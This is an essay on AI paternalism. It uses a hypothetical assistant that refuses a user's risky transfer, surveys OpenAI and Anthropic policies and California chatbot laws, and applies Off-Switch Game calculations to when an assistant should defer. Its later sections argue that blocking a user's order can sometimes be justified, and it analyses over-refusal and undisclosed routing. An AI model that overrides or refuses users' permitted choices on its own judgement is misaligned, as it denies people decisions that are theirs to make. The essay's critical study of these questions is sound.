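A friend who thinks everyone should own a home affects a handful of people, but a company that builds the same opinion into its assistant could affect tens of millions, few of whom would know it was an opinion. *Positive Alignment* calls this a moral "chokepoint". It proposes spreading the decisions across many communities and institutions, which could adapt a shared model to their own values.

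A hard paternalist could also point out that internal paternalism needs no single idea of a good life, since the assistant would hold Ana to her values and her sister to her own. Both answers help, but one company would still write the rules for inferring everyone's values, and an error in those rules would affect all its customers in the same direction. If communities set the values, Ana could be left with a community whose views on money she doesn't share. Competition between providers protects her only if she can take her records to another provider and learn beforehand what each assistant will refuse.

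### Mistakes and appeals

Pope's list of standard objections to hard paternalism includes the value of choice for personal development. People learn to handle money partly by losing some of it. The hard paternalist can reply that Ana would learn much the same lesson from losing 400 euros as from losing 20,000, and would be better able to use it. An assistant could allow small mistakes and stop ruinous ones, as the condition about significant harm implies.

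This answers the objection for skills but works less well for values, because people sometimes find out what they care about only by risking it. Ana might lose the money and discover that she never much wanted a flat, or that she wanted it more than she had realised. She could not learn this by risking only 400 euros. Still, it is hard to believe that many people would choose to pay 20,000 euros to learn it, and those who would can say so.

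A refusal is also harder to accept if nobody will reconsider it. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It screens all the patient's medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, and it cannot take that innocent explanation into account. The patient can appeal to a doctor, who could, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises get labelled as overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so they have strong reasons to reject the appeal.

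Ana would therefore need more than a helpline. The company would have to tell her why the assistant refused, let her add facts that it lacked, and put her case before someone who can release the money without being penalised for it. That person would also have to answer quickly, since a month's delay would have the same effect as a refusal. Reviewing every refusal would be expensive, which gives the company a good reason to refuse rarely. Without such a review, it is hard to see how the company could claim the strong evidence that Pope requires, because Ana, who knows most about her own reasons, would have had no chance to correct any mistakes.

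## What AI companies and lawmakers allow systems to override

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on when their systems may override a user. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Both companies would mostly leave Ana's decision to her. They make exceptions for teenagers, people in distress and conversations about violence, and California law now requires some of those exceptions.

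### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions outrank a developer's and a developer's outrank a user's. Hard rules, which neither developers nor users can change, mostly forbid help with catastrophes, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Other rules are defaults that people can change. Someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to defend the idea.

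OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency includes helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

Being faithful to a user's request means more than following it literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes someone who asks for help comparing job offers after mentioning that she likes predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it tells her what it is assuming and lets her correct it. A user can also ask for answers from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume she wants this based on what it thinks she would like to hear.

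In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model should now check with users who might not endorse their requests on reflection. The revision also lets users explicitly override the guidance on side effects, which favours reversible actions. An assistant that followed these rules would probably ask Ana whether she wanted to empty her flat fund, and buy the token if she said yes. This is close to soft paternalism, but Feinberg would have the assistant ask only whether her choice was voluntary, and people can voluntarily do things they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

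The assistant's evidence would be the conversation and whatever it remembers about her. She would see the question and could settle it by answering.

But the chain of command limits Ana's authority. If another company built her assistant on an OpenAI model, that company can tell the model to refuse all transfers after midnight, and the company's instruction outranks hers.

OpenAI also overrides adults directly in some cases. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in October 2025 that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI placed that section at the "root" level, which users cannot override. Suppose a lonely man understands the risk and asks for a companion that pleads with him to stay in every evening. Refusing him is hard paternalism, but it is mild because he can still talk to the model and stay in.

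OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Ana's case would be difficult if she had answered the question, understood the risk and still wanted to send everything.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution covers cases like hers more directly. When a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and it accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection.

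This is van Oosterum's weighing with a presumption in favour of the user. Ana would usually get her choice, but a large enough threat to her welfare could still justify a refusal.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make it easier for Ana to predict what the system will refuse, but judgement can take account of facts that no rule anticipated, such as her four cancelled orders. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it won't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Ana would therefore know about a refusal and could argue with Claude about it, though she might have to guess the reason.

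### Moving distressed users to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations to more advanced models. According to Philenews' *Νέο εργαλείο γονικού ελέγχου στο ChatGPT* (2025), the company's reason was that those models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The announcement came shortly after the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died by suicide at sixteen, sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death.

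Many subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model they liked for its warmth, found that a different model was answering some of their messages. They complained that OpenAI had switched models without telling them and was treating adults like children.

ChatGPT switches models based on what the user writes, for example when a message shows signs of acute distress. It names the active model only when the user asks, and in its note of 3 October 2025 OpenAI mentions no way to turn the switching off. By then the company was sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as the slower reasoning model it had used before.

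A soft paternalist would ask the user about his distress, but the router, the software that picks the model, gives a novelist writing about despair no chance to explain. The user still gets an answer, though, perhaps a better one, and a question about his state of mind might bother him more than a change of model.

OpenAI's secrecy about switching models is harder to defend. Adding a line to say that another model had answered would take almost no effort and might not reduce the benefit much. The subscribers' complaint about GPT-4o no longer applies, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

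### Teenagers and adults mistaken for teenagers

CHIP, a Polish technology site, reports that early in 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates a user's age from how they write and what they discuss. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT switches them to a version for teenagers, even if they have done nothing worrying. Even an accurate system will misjudge many adults, who may learn of the mistake only when ChatGPT declines something it does for other adults. They can correct it by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company, though some will reasonably prefer to accept the restrictions.

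The case for overriding a user's preferences is stronger on nearly every view when the user really is a teenager. Groll's right belongs only to competent people, and soft paternalists may step in when someone is too young to understand a choice. Under OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities, substance misuse, sexualised or violent role-play and attempts to hide harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve trusted adults. But competence develops gradually, and a 17-year-old may understand some of these risks as well as her parents do.

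By August 2026, OpenAI was presenting the teenagers' version as ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens* compares some of its settings with those for adults, and the company announced the restrictions on violence in October:

| Measure | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | After an extended conversation | The same, but more often |
| Alerts about self-harm | May go to a contact the user has nominated | Go automatically to a parent with a linked account |
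| Practical information about weapons | Limits on details of past mass attacks | Also restricted when there is no sign of violent intent |
| Suspension for repeated talk of violence | Possible | Possible, and OpenAI tells the parents |

OpenAI's alerts override the wishes of adults and teenagers in different ways. An adult who nominates a contact has consented to a later message to that person. A teenager whose account is linked to her parents' hasn't agreed to any particular alert, and her parents decide whether to receive them. She can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells her parents.

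When OpenAI's automated system flags an exchange, trained staff review it before anyone contacts a parent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and thinks this is better than staying silent. By default, parents cannot read their children's chats, and OpenAI promises in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) to share only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager.

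The non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often warned parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*. A teenager can therefore lose some privacy without getting the protection meant to justify the loss.

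One parental setting follows the capacity-building view. Engadget reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that parents can switch on Study Mode, which gives hints first when a teenager asks for an answer, so that she learns more. Because a parent who knows her makes that decision, the setting avoids some of the objections to a company making it for everyone.

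### How far OpenAI treats adults like adults

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented age prediction as a way for ChatGPT to restrict teenagers more and, in return, "treat adults like adults". In October 2025 he promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI then postponed this.

The Model Spec's defaults implement part of the policy, since adults can change the model's tone, viewpoint and much else. But OpenAI's *Usage Policies* forbid users of any age from using its services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They would bar Tom, the competent man who wants to die after a disappointment, from using ChatGPT to plan his suicide.

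A defender of Tom's sovereignty could accept that refusal, because his right not to be stopped doesn't entitle him to a company's help. Disordered eating is a harder case, because an adult might want help with an extreme fast that she considers a religious discipline. If ChatGPT refuses because it treats the fast itself as proof of illness, it repeats the circular argument Feinberg rejected.

### Protecting other people, the company or the model

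Some overrides aren't mainly for the user's good. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced measures against violence that would take effect over the following weeks. Income Magazine reports that ChatGPT may end conversations with users of any age who seem persistently preoccupied with violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend users who repeatedly have such conversations. OpenAI will also limit the details ChatGPT gives all users about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them.

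A restriction of this kind is meant to prevent violence against other people, so even Mill could support it if it worked, though he would want to know how good the evidence was. OpenAI is acting on an apparent preoccupation with violence, which a historian of massacres might also show. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that look for signals in what users write and do, and an assessment of the accounts those systems flag. Users would almost certainly notice a closed conversation or a suspended account, and OpenAI's usage policies let anyone appeal if the company has enforced them by mistake.

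OpenAI's restriction on teenagers is broader. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes the company saying it will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems "even when there's no sign of violent intent". A girl who asks how her family's alarm works could lose a useful answer because another teenager might misuse it. She can still ask for help with preventing violence or finding a trusted adult.

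Measures like these can also protect the company. OpenAI faced a wrongful-death suit, and Altman had apologised for not alerting police to a user's chats before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. CHIP suggests that the new restrictions are partly a legal defence, and OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the goals behind the Model Spec. These motives don't make the restrictions wrong, but they make it harder to say whether the restrictions are paternalistic. A company worried about lawsuits may also restrict more than its users' safety requires.

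Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* lists a clearer case of protecting others. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings and temporary pauses in access to interrupt behaviour linked to the sexual exploitation of children. The justification for the pauses does not depend on whether they also benefit the user.

Anthropic lets Claude end abusive conversations for the model's own sake. The company first gave some Claude models this ability in August 2025 and described it as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters. Claude was to use it only in extreme cases, after trying to redirect the conversation, and never when users might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Users could start a new chat immediately.

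When Claude ends an abusive conversation, the effect on the user is much the same as when ChatGPT cuts off someone fixated on violence, since neither user can continue the conversation. But to justify it, Anthropic needs some reason to think that abuse could be bad for Claude, while OpenAI needs some reason to think that the user could hurt somebody. Neither company has to show that the user is incompetent or choosing badly, so he can't object that it has taken over a decision about his own good.

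### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots used by adults as well as children. These are systems capable of an ongoing relationship with a user. A California State Assembly analysis explains that a company may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring the user to crisis services. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025), the company must also publish the protocol and has further duties to users it knows are minors.

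The referral is a warning that leaves the user free to continue, so Thaler, Sunstein and Feinberg could all accept it. Preventing the content is more intrusive. The system could refuse a widow who wants to talk through her husband's suicide, even though she is in no danger. How often this happens will depend on the protocol. A careful one would block encouragement and instructions but allow conversations about grief, though a cautious company might block the whole subject.

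The law gives companies a reason to be cautious. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* describes a limited right to sue for users who can show that a company's failure to comply injured them. The widow would have no such claim if the company complied too zealously. She would see the refusal but have no obvious legal way to contest it.

A second law, California's Senate Bill 1119, goes much further for minors. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group that opposes the law, the default settings limit a minor's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a time and two hours a day. They also prevent the chatbot from remembering past conversations or sending notifications, and only a parent can change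 these settings.

Parents can change these settings, so for them they are defaults in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, but the hour is a fixed limit for a 16-year-old who wants to finish a story she has been writing with a chatbot. The evidence for stopping her is her age, and she can contest the limit only by persuading a parent.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from encouraging suicide or drug use, claiming to be human, urging a minor to hide her use of the chatbot, or flattering her excessively. Most of these rules restrict the company to protect the child, which makes them impure paternalism in Dworkin's terms. Some may not override the child at all. A girl who believes she is talking to a person hasn't chosen to talk to a machine, so the ban on claiming to be human protects her ability to choose. But if she asks for lavish praise because it cheers her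 up, the rule on flattery overrides her preference.

*A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists further duties. Companies must notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when they know that the child has self-harmed. Independent auditors must check compliance and report to the state's attorney general. Families can sue over failures in crisis referrals, parental notices, default settings or the rules on outputs. As with the earlier law, this right to sue applies when a teenager gets too little protection, but not when they get too much.

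FIRE argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it. Its argument relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that the state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. FIRE also objects that phrases such as "excessive praise" are too vague, that an hourly limit cuts off lawful conversation, and that switching off memory leaves the user with less information.

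The objection about vagueness is persuasive. A company that can't tell how much praise is excessive will probably make its chatbot colder with every minor, including those who need encouragement. The time limit is easier to defend because it applies whatever the conversation is about, and American courts usually examine rules about the content of speech more strictly than rules about when people may speak. It also helps that parents can lift the limit, but perhaps less than it seems, because the Court observed in *Brown* that a law of that kind imposes the government's authority subject only to a parent's veto.

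FIRE also worries about the effect on adults. A company can apply the children's rules to everybody, or it can identify minors from an age signal, which devices will produce by asking for the user's age during account setup. Padilla's office calls the signal privacy-protective, while FIRE fears that checking ages will lead to demands for identity documents and make anonymous use harder. If the device only asks for a birth date, adults give up little privacy, but children can easily lie. Stricter checks would catch more children but reduce more adults' privacy. Most companies will probably prefer using the signal to cutting adults off after two hours a day. But if a company treated everyone without a signal as a child, adults with older devices could be unable to turn a chatbot's memory back on, because only a parent may do that under the children's rules.

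## Whether a machine can disrespect the person it overrides

People write the rules for AI systems, but Ana's assistant can refuse a transfer at 2 a.m. without anyone at her provider reviewing it. The software compares her order with her records and declines it. Most philosophers define paternalism partly by its motive. Dworkin's paternalist, for example, interferes because he believes it will do the other person good. Many people doubt that an AI system believes anything. If they are right, either someone other than the assistant is the paternalist or the refusal isn't paternalism.

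### Who the paternalist is

One answer is that the company is the paternalist and the assistant is its instrument, like a television timer that a parent uses to restrict a child. This answer fits a fixed rule well. If a product manager has the assistant hold every transfer above 5,000 euros after midnight because she thinks customers will regret them, the motive is hers. The answer fits less well if engineers train a model on millions of past orders and the model flags Ana's order because of a pattern nobody has examined. The company wanted to protect its customers in general, but nobody there decided that Ana needed protection tonight.

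Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the system itself can be the paternalist. He imagines an app that compares a user's health data with other people's, works out which behaviour would benefit her, and uses whatever kind of persuasion has worked best. He accepts that the app has no intentions or concept of anyone's good, so he loosens Dworkin's definition of paternalism. Under his version, an app is paternalistic if it pursues a goal, behaves *as if* it had a notion of the user's good, and interferes with her choices without her consent. Installing the app is not consent to everything it does later. If it stops suggesting certain foods because it has detected a possible intolerance, the user cannot have agreed to an omission she doesn't know about.

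A reviewer suggested that if a health insurer makes patients use the app, the insurer is the real paternalist. Kühler replies that when parents tell an older child to watch a younger one, the parents may be paternalists, but so is the older child who does the interfering. The analogy shows that there can be two paternalists at once. It is less convincing evidence that an app can be one of them, because the older child has beliefs about what is good for the younger one and can apologise for getting it wrong.

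The third answer is that the override is paternalistic only in its effect. Suppose the company trained its model to reduce disputed payments, and orders like Ana's often end in disputes. Nobody was trying to benefit her, but the override still takes away her choice and protects her savings.

Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), would allow that an act like this can be paternalistic. He describes a park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect delicate lichens, without thinking about the climbers who use a difficult ledge there. There have been accidents on the ledge, so the climbers take the ban as a judgement on their ability to look after themselves. Cornell thinks the ranger has been paternalistic by accident. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, thinks the climbers have misunderstood the ban. Turner's view is closer to how people normally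 use the word "paternalistic", though the ban still prevents the climbers from using the ledge.

Engineers could help settle which answer fits Ana's case by running her order again after telling the system that she has another 300,000 euros in savings. If it then makes the transfer, it is probably responding to an estimate of how the loss would affect her, which gives Kühler's answer some support. The test is imperfect because wealthier customers may also dispute fewer payments, and the system could be responding to that instead. If the refusal doesn't depend on her welfare, the company's design documents and training targets matter more. They may show that someone chose the rule for the customers' good, which would make the company the paternalist, or that nobody did, which would make the override paternalistic at most in its effect. If the company built the system to estimate and protect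 its customers' welfare, both the company and the system may be paternalists.

### Who sets the goal

Even if a health app chooses how to interfere, it doesn't choose its goal. Kühler points out that its programmers define health in advance, in terms of things an app can measure, such as weight, calories and steps. The app cannot tell whether a user values health for its own sake or as a means to something else, because it has no other goal to compare health with. It also cannot defend its goal to someone who would rather enjoy her dinners. Kühler thinks the goal has to be justified through a public debate about what health is and how much it matters compared with other things in life. The chosen measure may also suit some groups badly.

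Medical ethicists have a similar debate. Milian and Bhattacharyya's *Artificial intelligence paternalism* (2023) discusses the subject in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and Rosalind McDougall's earlier article, *Computer knows best?* (2019), calls for "value-flexibility" in medical AI. This might be needed in cancer treatment, where a system that ranks treatments by expected survival could put an exhausting course of chemotherapy first for a patient who would prefer fewer but better months. If her doctor follows the ranking without asking her, neither of them may notice that the system's designers made a value judgement when they chose to rank by survival.

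Ana's assistant is more flexible than Kühler's app because it can record that she wants a flat and also enjoys taking risks. But someone at the company still decided how it should weigh what she says tonight against what she said in March. The system may have picked out her order on its own, but the company has to justify what it built the system to achieve.

### The insult in being overridden

Some philosophers think paternalism wrongs people because it reflects a low opinion of their judgement. On Seana Shiffrin's account, a paternalist takes over something that is someone else's to decide because she thinks her own judgement or agency is better. She need not be trying to benefit anyone. She might take over someone's question at a seminar because she wants it put properly. Shiffrin thinks acting on this motive is a "special sort of insult" to a competent person. Jonathan Quong similarly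 argues that a paternalist treats someone as unable to pursue her own interests effectively, and so diminishes her status as a free and equal citizen. He thinks this always counts against paternalism, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Cornell, who also thinks the wrong is an insult, gives an example that helps show why gentle interference can hurt more than force. A woman admits she works too much. In one version, her husband has her Friday meetings rescheduled, takes her briefcase and pulls her out the door for a weekend of sailing, which she loves. In the other, he says he respects her choices but hides her phone, gets their daughter to call the office and say she misses her, and is slow to pass on messages. Cornell finds the second husband worse. His constant steering implies that she can't run her life, whereas the sailing trip implies only that she is wrong about this Friday.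 An assistant that Ana uses every day could easily come to steer her as the second husband does.

The objection to Cholbi that mistrust can be accurate also applies here, and *Paternalism at a Distance* raises it against Quong. People have equal moral status however well they choose, so it is hard to see how a well-founded belief that someone chooses badly could deny that status. According to the paper, paternalism can instead damage a person's *social* status, because others may look down on people who seem to need help. The assistant can damage Ana's social status in this way by messaging her sister, even if the software has no opinion of Ana.

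Quong also objects to paternalists who see weaknesses in others that they don't see in themselves. *Paternalism at a Distance* replies that a state, considered as an institution, can't make that comparison, because it has no willpower of its own and faces no temptations such as sugary drinks. An assistant likewise has no savings to gamble or friends to envy. But its designers do, and if they leave the hold switched off on their own accounts, Ana has some reason to think they look down on her.

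### When nobody has an opinion of Ana

If the insult lies in the motive, the designers can insult Ana even though neither the software nor anyone at the company has an opinion of her, because they may have an opinion of customers like her. Suppose the model gives each order a regret score between 0 and 1, and the designers have it refuse anything above 0.8 because they trust its prediction more than the customer's judgement. They decided in advance to override Ana if her order scored 0.83. A teacher who announces in August that pupils who fail the spelling test may not choose their own books likewise has a low opinion of those pupils' choices, without knowing who they will be. The insult Shiffrin describes therefore remains, though it is less personal. It disappears if the company trained the model only to reduce disputes.

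Designers can also write a higher opinion of users into a system. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification under which a model should treat users as intelligent adults, make risks clear and then respect their choice. The specification describes withholding help on the assumption that someone "cannot handle it" as disrespectful and usually mistaken. If an assistant trained on it refuses to help Ana because the training didn't fully work, she might well feel slighted even though nobody meant to slight her.

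Cornell can explain Ana's reaction because he thinks the insult lies in what an act expresses. On his account, an act is paternalistic if it gives someone a benefit and implies that the actor knows better than they do what will benefit them. What the act implies depends on the context and the other justifications available. A guest who comes to a cocktail party dressed as a pirate can be rude to his hosts even if he only meant to be funny. Similarly, Ana's assistant could insult her without having any attitude toward her.

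Turner argues that this account makes secret paternalism impossible, which is a serious problem when software does the overriding. If the assistant filters tokens out of Ana's news and nobody outside the company finds out, the filter expresses nothing. Yet Cholbi had good reason to rank such interference among the worst. Turner also objects that, on this account, good public relations could remove the wrong. A company could rename its "wellbeing hold" a "security hold", and if everyone believed the new name, the insult would be gone even though the company's motive and Ana's position were the same. Turner prefers to explain the wrong by the loss of autonomy.

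Accounts based on control don't have these problems, because Ana can lose control of a decision even if nobody thinks badly of her and she never finds out. But some still depend on what the override is for. The right in Groll's account protects her only from acts done for her good, and the right in Parry's, as LSE describes it, concerns how others use that good. If a system has no reasons of its own, anyone applying these two accounts has to look at its makers' reasons instead. Sheintul's account is easier to apply, because Ana doesn't need to know how the system works or why anyone built it.

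The insult can still make an override worse. Ana would probably mind being told "you make poor decisions at night" more than being told "transfers reopen at nine", even though the wait is the same.

### Judging everyone or judging Ana

*Paternalism at a Distance* argues for general rules partly in reply to Quong, who compared a friend who offers you 50 dollars to visit a natural park with a state that subsidises the park for everyone. Quong thought the friend's offer was easier to justify because she knows you well. The paper takes the opposite view. Suppose a stranger posts free park tickets through letterboxes at random because she thinks people neglect nature. That is eccentric but harmless. If she instead wrote that she knows you and has noticed your failure to appreciate nature, it would be much more unpleasant, and perhaps no less so if she were right.

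A limit on all night-time transfers is like the random tickets, while a hold based on Ana's cancelled orders is like the personal letter. *Behavior Latticing* warns that users may feel uncomfortable being "perceived" by an AI system, especially when its insights seem critical. A company that wants to avoid insulting its customers therefore has a reason to prefer uniform limits.

Accuracy favours personal ones. Suppose customers place 2,000 large orders after midnight each month and would regret 300 of them. These figures are invented. A uniform hold catches all 300 but needlessly delays the other 1,700. A model that catches 80% of the regretted orders and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would hold 240 + 170 = 410 orders. It would miss 60 that customers regret, but it would spare 1,530 a needless delay. Let *c* be the cost of a needless delay, *m* the cost of missing an order that the customer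 regrets, and *i* the cost to a customer of being singled out. The personalised hold does less harm than the uniform one if

1,530c > 60m + 410i

If customers can cancel the hold with one tap, *c* is close to zero, so accuracy helps them very little and the uniform hold is probably better. If the assistant refuses orders outright, *c* could be large. A company that refused all 2,000 orders would stop 1,700 purchases that nobody would have regretted, so the case for personalising is much stronger. But being singled out is also likely to hurt most when the order is refused outright.

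A company might compromise by holding only the orders of a higher-risk group, such as customers who are often overdrawn. *Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) argues that such selective treatment is disrespectful even when it benefits people, because it denies or neglects only some people's power over their own good. It also identifies a dilemma when groups face different risks. If the hold applies to everyone, it delays many customers who don't need it, but if it applies only to those who are often overdrawn, wealthier customers can gamble at once while poorer ones wait. Begon also cautions that the line between competent and incompetent people can reflect an existing mistrust of certain groups.

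The advantage of distance is also easy to lose. *Paternalism at a Distance* says this advantage depends on whether the people in government show that they don't look down on citizens, and companies would have to show the same. If an assistant enforces a rule for all customers by telling Ana, "Ana, I think you should sleep on this", she will take it as a judgement about her. A plain notice that the company holds all transfers above 5,000 euros until morning would be less insulting and more accurate.

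### Restrictions meant to prevent lawsuits

Companies often have several reasons for a restriction. Cornell uses a similar problem with laws to argue against defining paternalism by intention. Some legislators may vote for a motorcycle helmet law to protect riders, others to save on health care, and others because a helmet manufacturer gave them money. He thinks looking for a single intention behind the law is hopeless. Turner is less sure that the problem can't be solved. It may be easier to solve for a company, which often has a record of who approved a restriction and why.

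Whether the company would have imposed the restriction without its concern for users can be a misleading test of paternalism, as Cornell shows. If every legislator voted for the helmet law to save riders from themselves, the law would be clearly paternalistic, even if the legislature would otherwise have passed it to save money. Likewise, a company that blocked Ana's transfer for her own good acted paternalistically, even if its lawyers would have insisted on the block anyway.

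If a company restricts users mainly to avoid lawsuits, most of those restrictions aren't paternalistic on a motive-based account. The company may have no view about what is good for Ana and only expect her to sue. That motive is less presumptuous than claiming to know her interests better than she does, and it gives the company no reason to interfere where nobody could sue. But it isn't clearly less insulting. Cornell thinks that defending helmet laws by their savings to the public is "quite a bit more abrasive", because it still implies that riders will choose badly and also implies that others care only about the cost. On a control account, Ana has lost the same decision whatever the company's motive.

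A company can also keep a restriction that does users more harm than good because it fears lawsuits. It might refuse to tell a man whether he can safely take two common painkillers together, because a wrong answer is more likely to get it sued than no answer. Such restrictions will often be worse for users than well-meant paternalism.

Companies should therefore be honest about their reasons. If the company tells Ana that it blocked her transfer for her own safety, she may spend an hour showing that she understands the token. If the company is actually worried about a lawsuit, she would do better to offer to sign a waiver. A company that accepts a valid waiver and makes the transfer was probably protecting itself. If it still refuses, it may be trying to protect Ana, or it may be worried about its reputation.

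## Whether systems know better than users what is good for them

A company that admits it blocked Ana's transfer for her own good still has to be right about what is good for her. Mill thought outsiders would usually be wrong about this. Computer scientists have since modeled a similar question: when a machine built to serve someone should carry out her order, and when it should act on its own estimate of her interests. Their models show what information an assistant would need before overriding Ana could be expected to help her. Studies of chatbots and of medical predictions give some idea of how much of that information such systems have.

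### Orders as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let people stop it. In the game, a robot can take an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The game also fits an assistant that must choose between following its own estimate of what is good for a user and leaving the decision to the user.

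Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average. The extra 4 comes from what her decision reveals about her interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting than by acting at once or switching itself off, and that waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

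Real people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly at rate e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. A more confident robot has less to learn from her. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

The case for deferring to someone depends on how unsure the robot is about her interests and how well her choices serve them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler couldn't tell if it was driving badly. They add that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the toddler's problem is limited reasoning.

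For people who reason imperfectly, they use a simple model in which the human allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, she misjudges an action worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time, but one worth +10 or −10 only about 12% of the time. If Ana is like this, her judgement is most reliable on her largest transfers, which are the ones a company would most like to stop. However, the model assumes this pattern, and it may not hold for her. People choose toothpaste often and get quick feedback, whereas someone might buy a speculative token with her life savings only once, in a hurry, because she is afraid of missing out.

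### Working out Ana's transfer

Ana's case differs slightly from the game because she gives her order before the assistant does anything. Suppose the transfer is worth either +10 or −10 to her, counting the money, the excitement and everything else she cares about. Before she speaks, the assistant thinks there is a probability q that the transfer is good for her. She misjudges transfers like this at rate e, whether they are good or bad. Once she has ordered it, the probability that it is good for her becomes

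p = q(1 − e) / (q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e)

Obeying is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p), and blocking the transfer is worth 0. Blocking has the higher expected value exactly when e is greater than q.

| Assistant's first estimate, q | Ana's error rate, e | Chance the transfer is good, given her order | Expected value of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 69% | +3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 37% | −2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 61% | +2.2 |
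| 0.05 | 0.1 | 32% | −3.6 |

Suppose the assistant initially sees a 20% chance that the transfer is right (q = 0.2), and Ana gives the wrong order 10% of the time (e = 0.1). The assistant should still make the transfer, because her order is strong enough evidence to outweigh its initial doubts. If she were wrong 30% of the time, her order would be weaker evidence and blocking the transfer would look better.

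A mistake about q can reverse this verdict. Suppose Ana's error rate is 0.3 and the assistant uses q = 0.2 when the correct figure is 0.4. It blocks the transfer expecting to save her 2.6, but leaves her 2.2 worse off. This mistake is easy to make. The assistant might have chosen 0.2 because 80% of people who bought similar tokens lost money, but some of those buyers may have expected to lose money and thought the excitement was worth the loss. Using a q that is too high can also cause an error. If Ana's error rate is 0.1 and the correct q is 0.05, an assistant that uses 0.2 will make a transfer that it should have blocked.

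The stakes matter too. If a bad transfer would cost Ana 30 and a good one would still bring her 10, obeying is worth about −2.3 even with q = 0.2 and e = 0.1. By this calculation, blocking can be better than obeying even when a user nearly always chooses well, if her rare mistakes are bad enough.

Asking her again can help. When q is 0.2 and e is 0.3, blocking looks better after one order. But if the assistant waits until morning, and she judges afresh and still wants the token, the chance that the transfer is good for her rises to 58%, and obeying is worth about +1.5. This assumes that her second judgement is independent of her first. If she still doesn't know that the issuer can block sales, she will probably repeat the same mistake, and her second answer will add very little information. The assistant should tell her this before it asks again.

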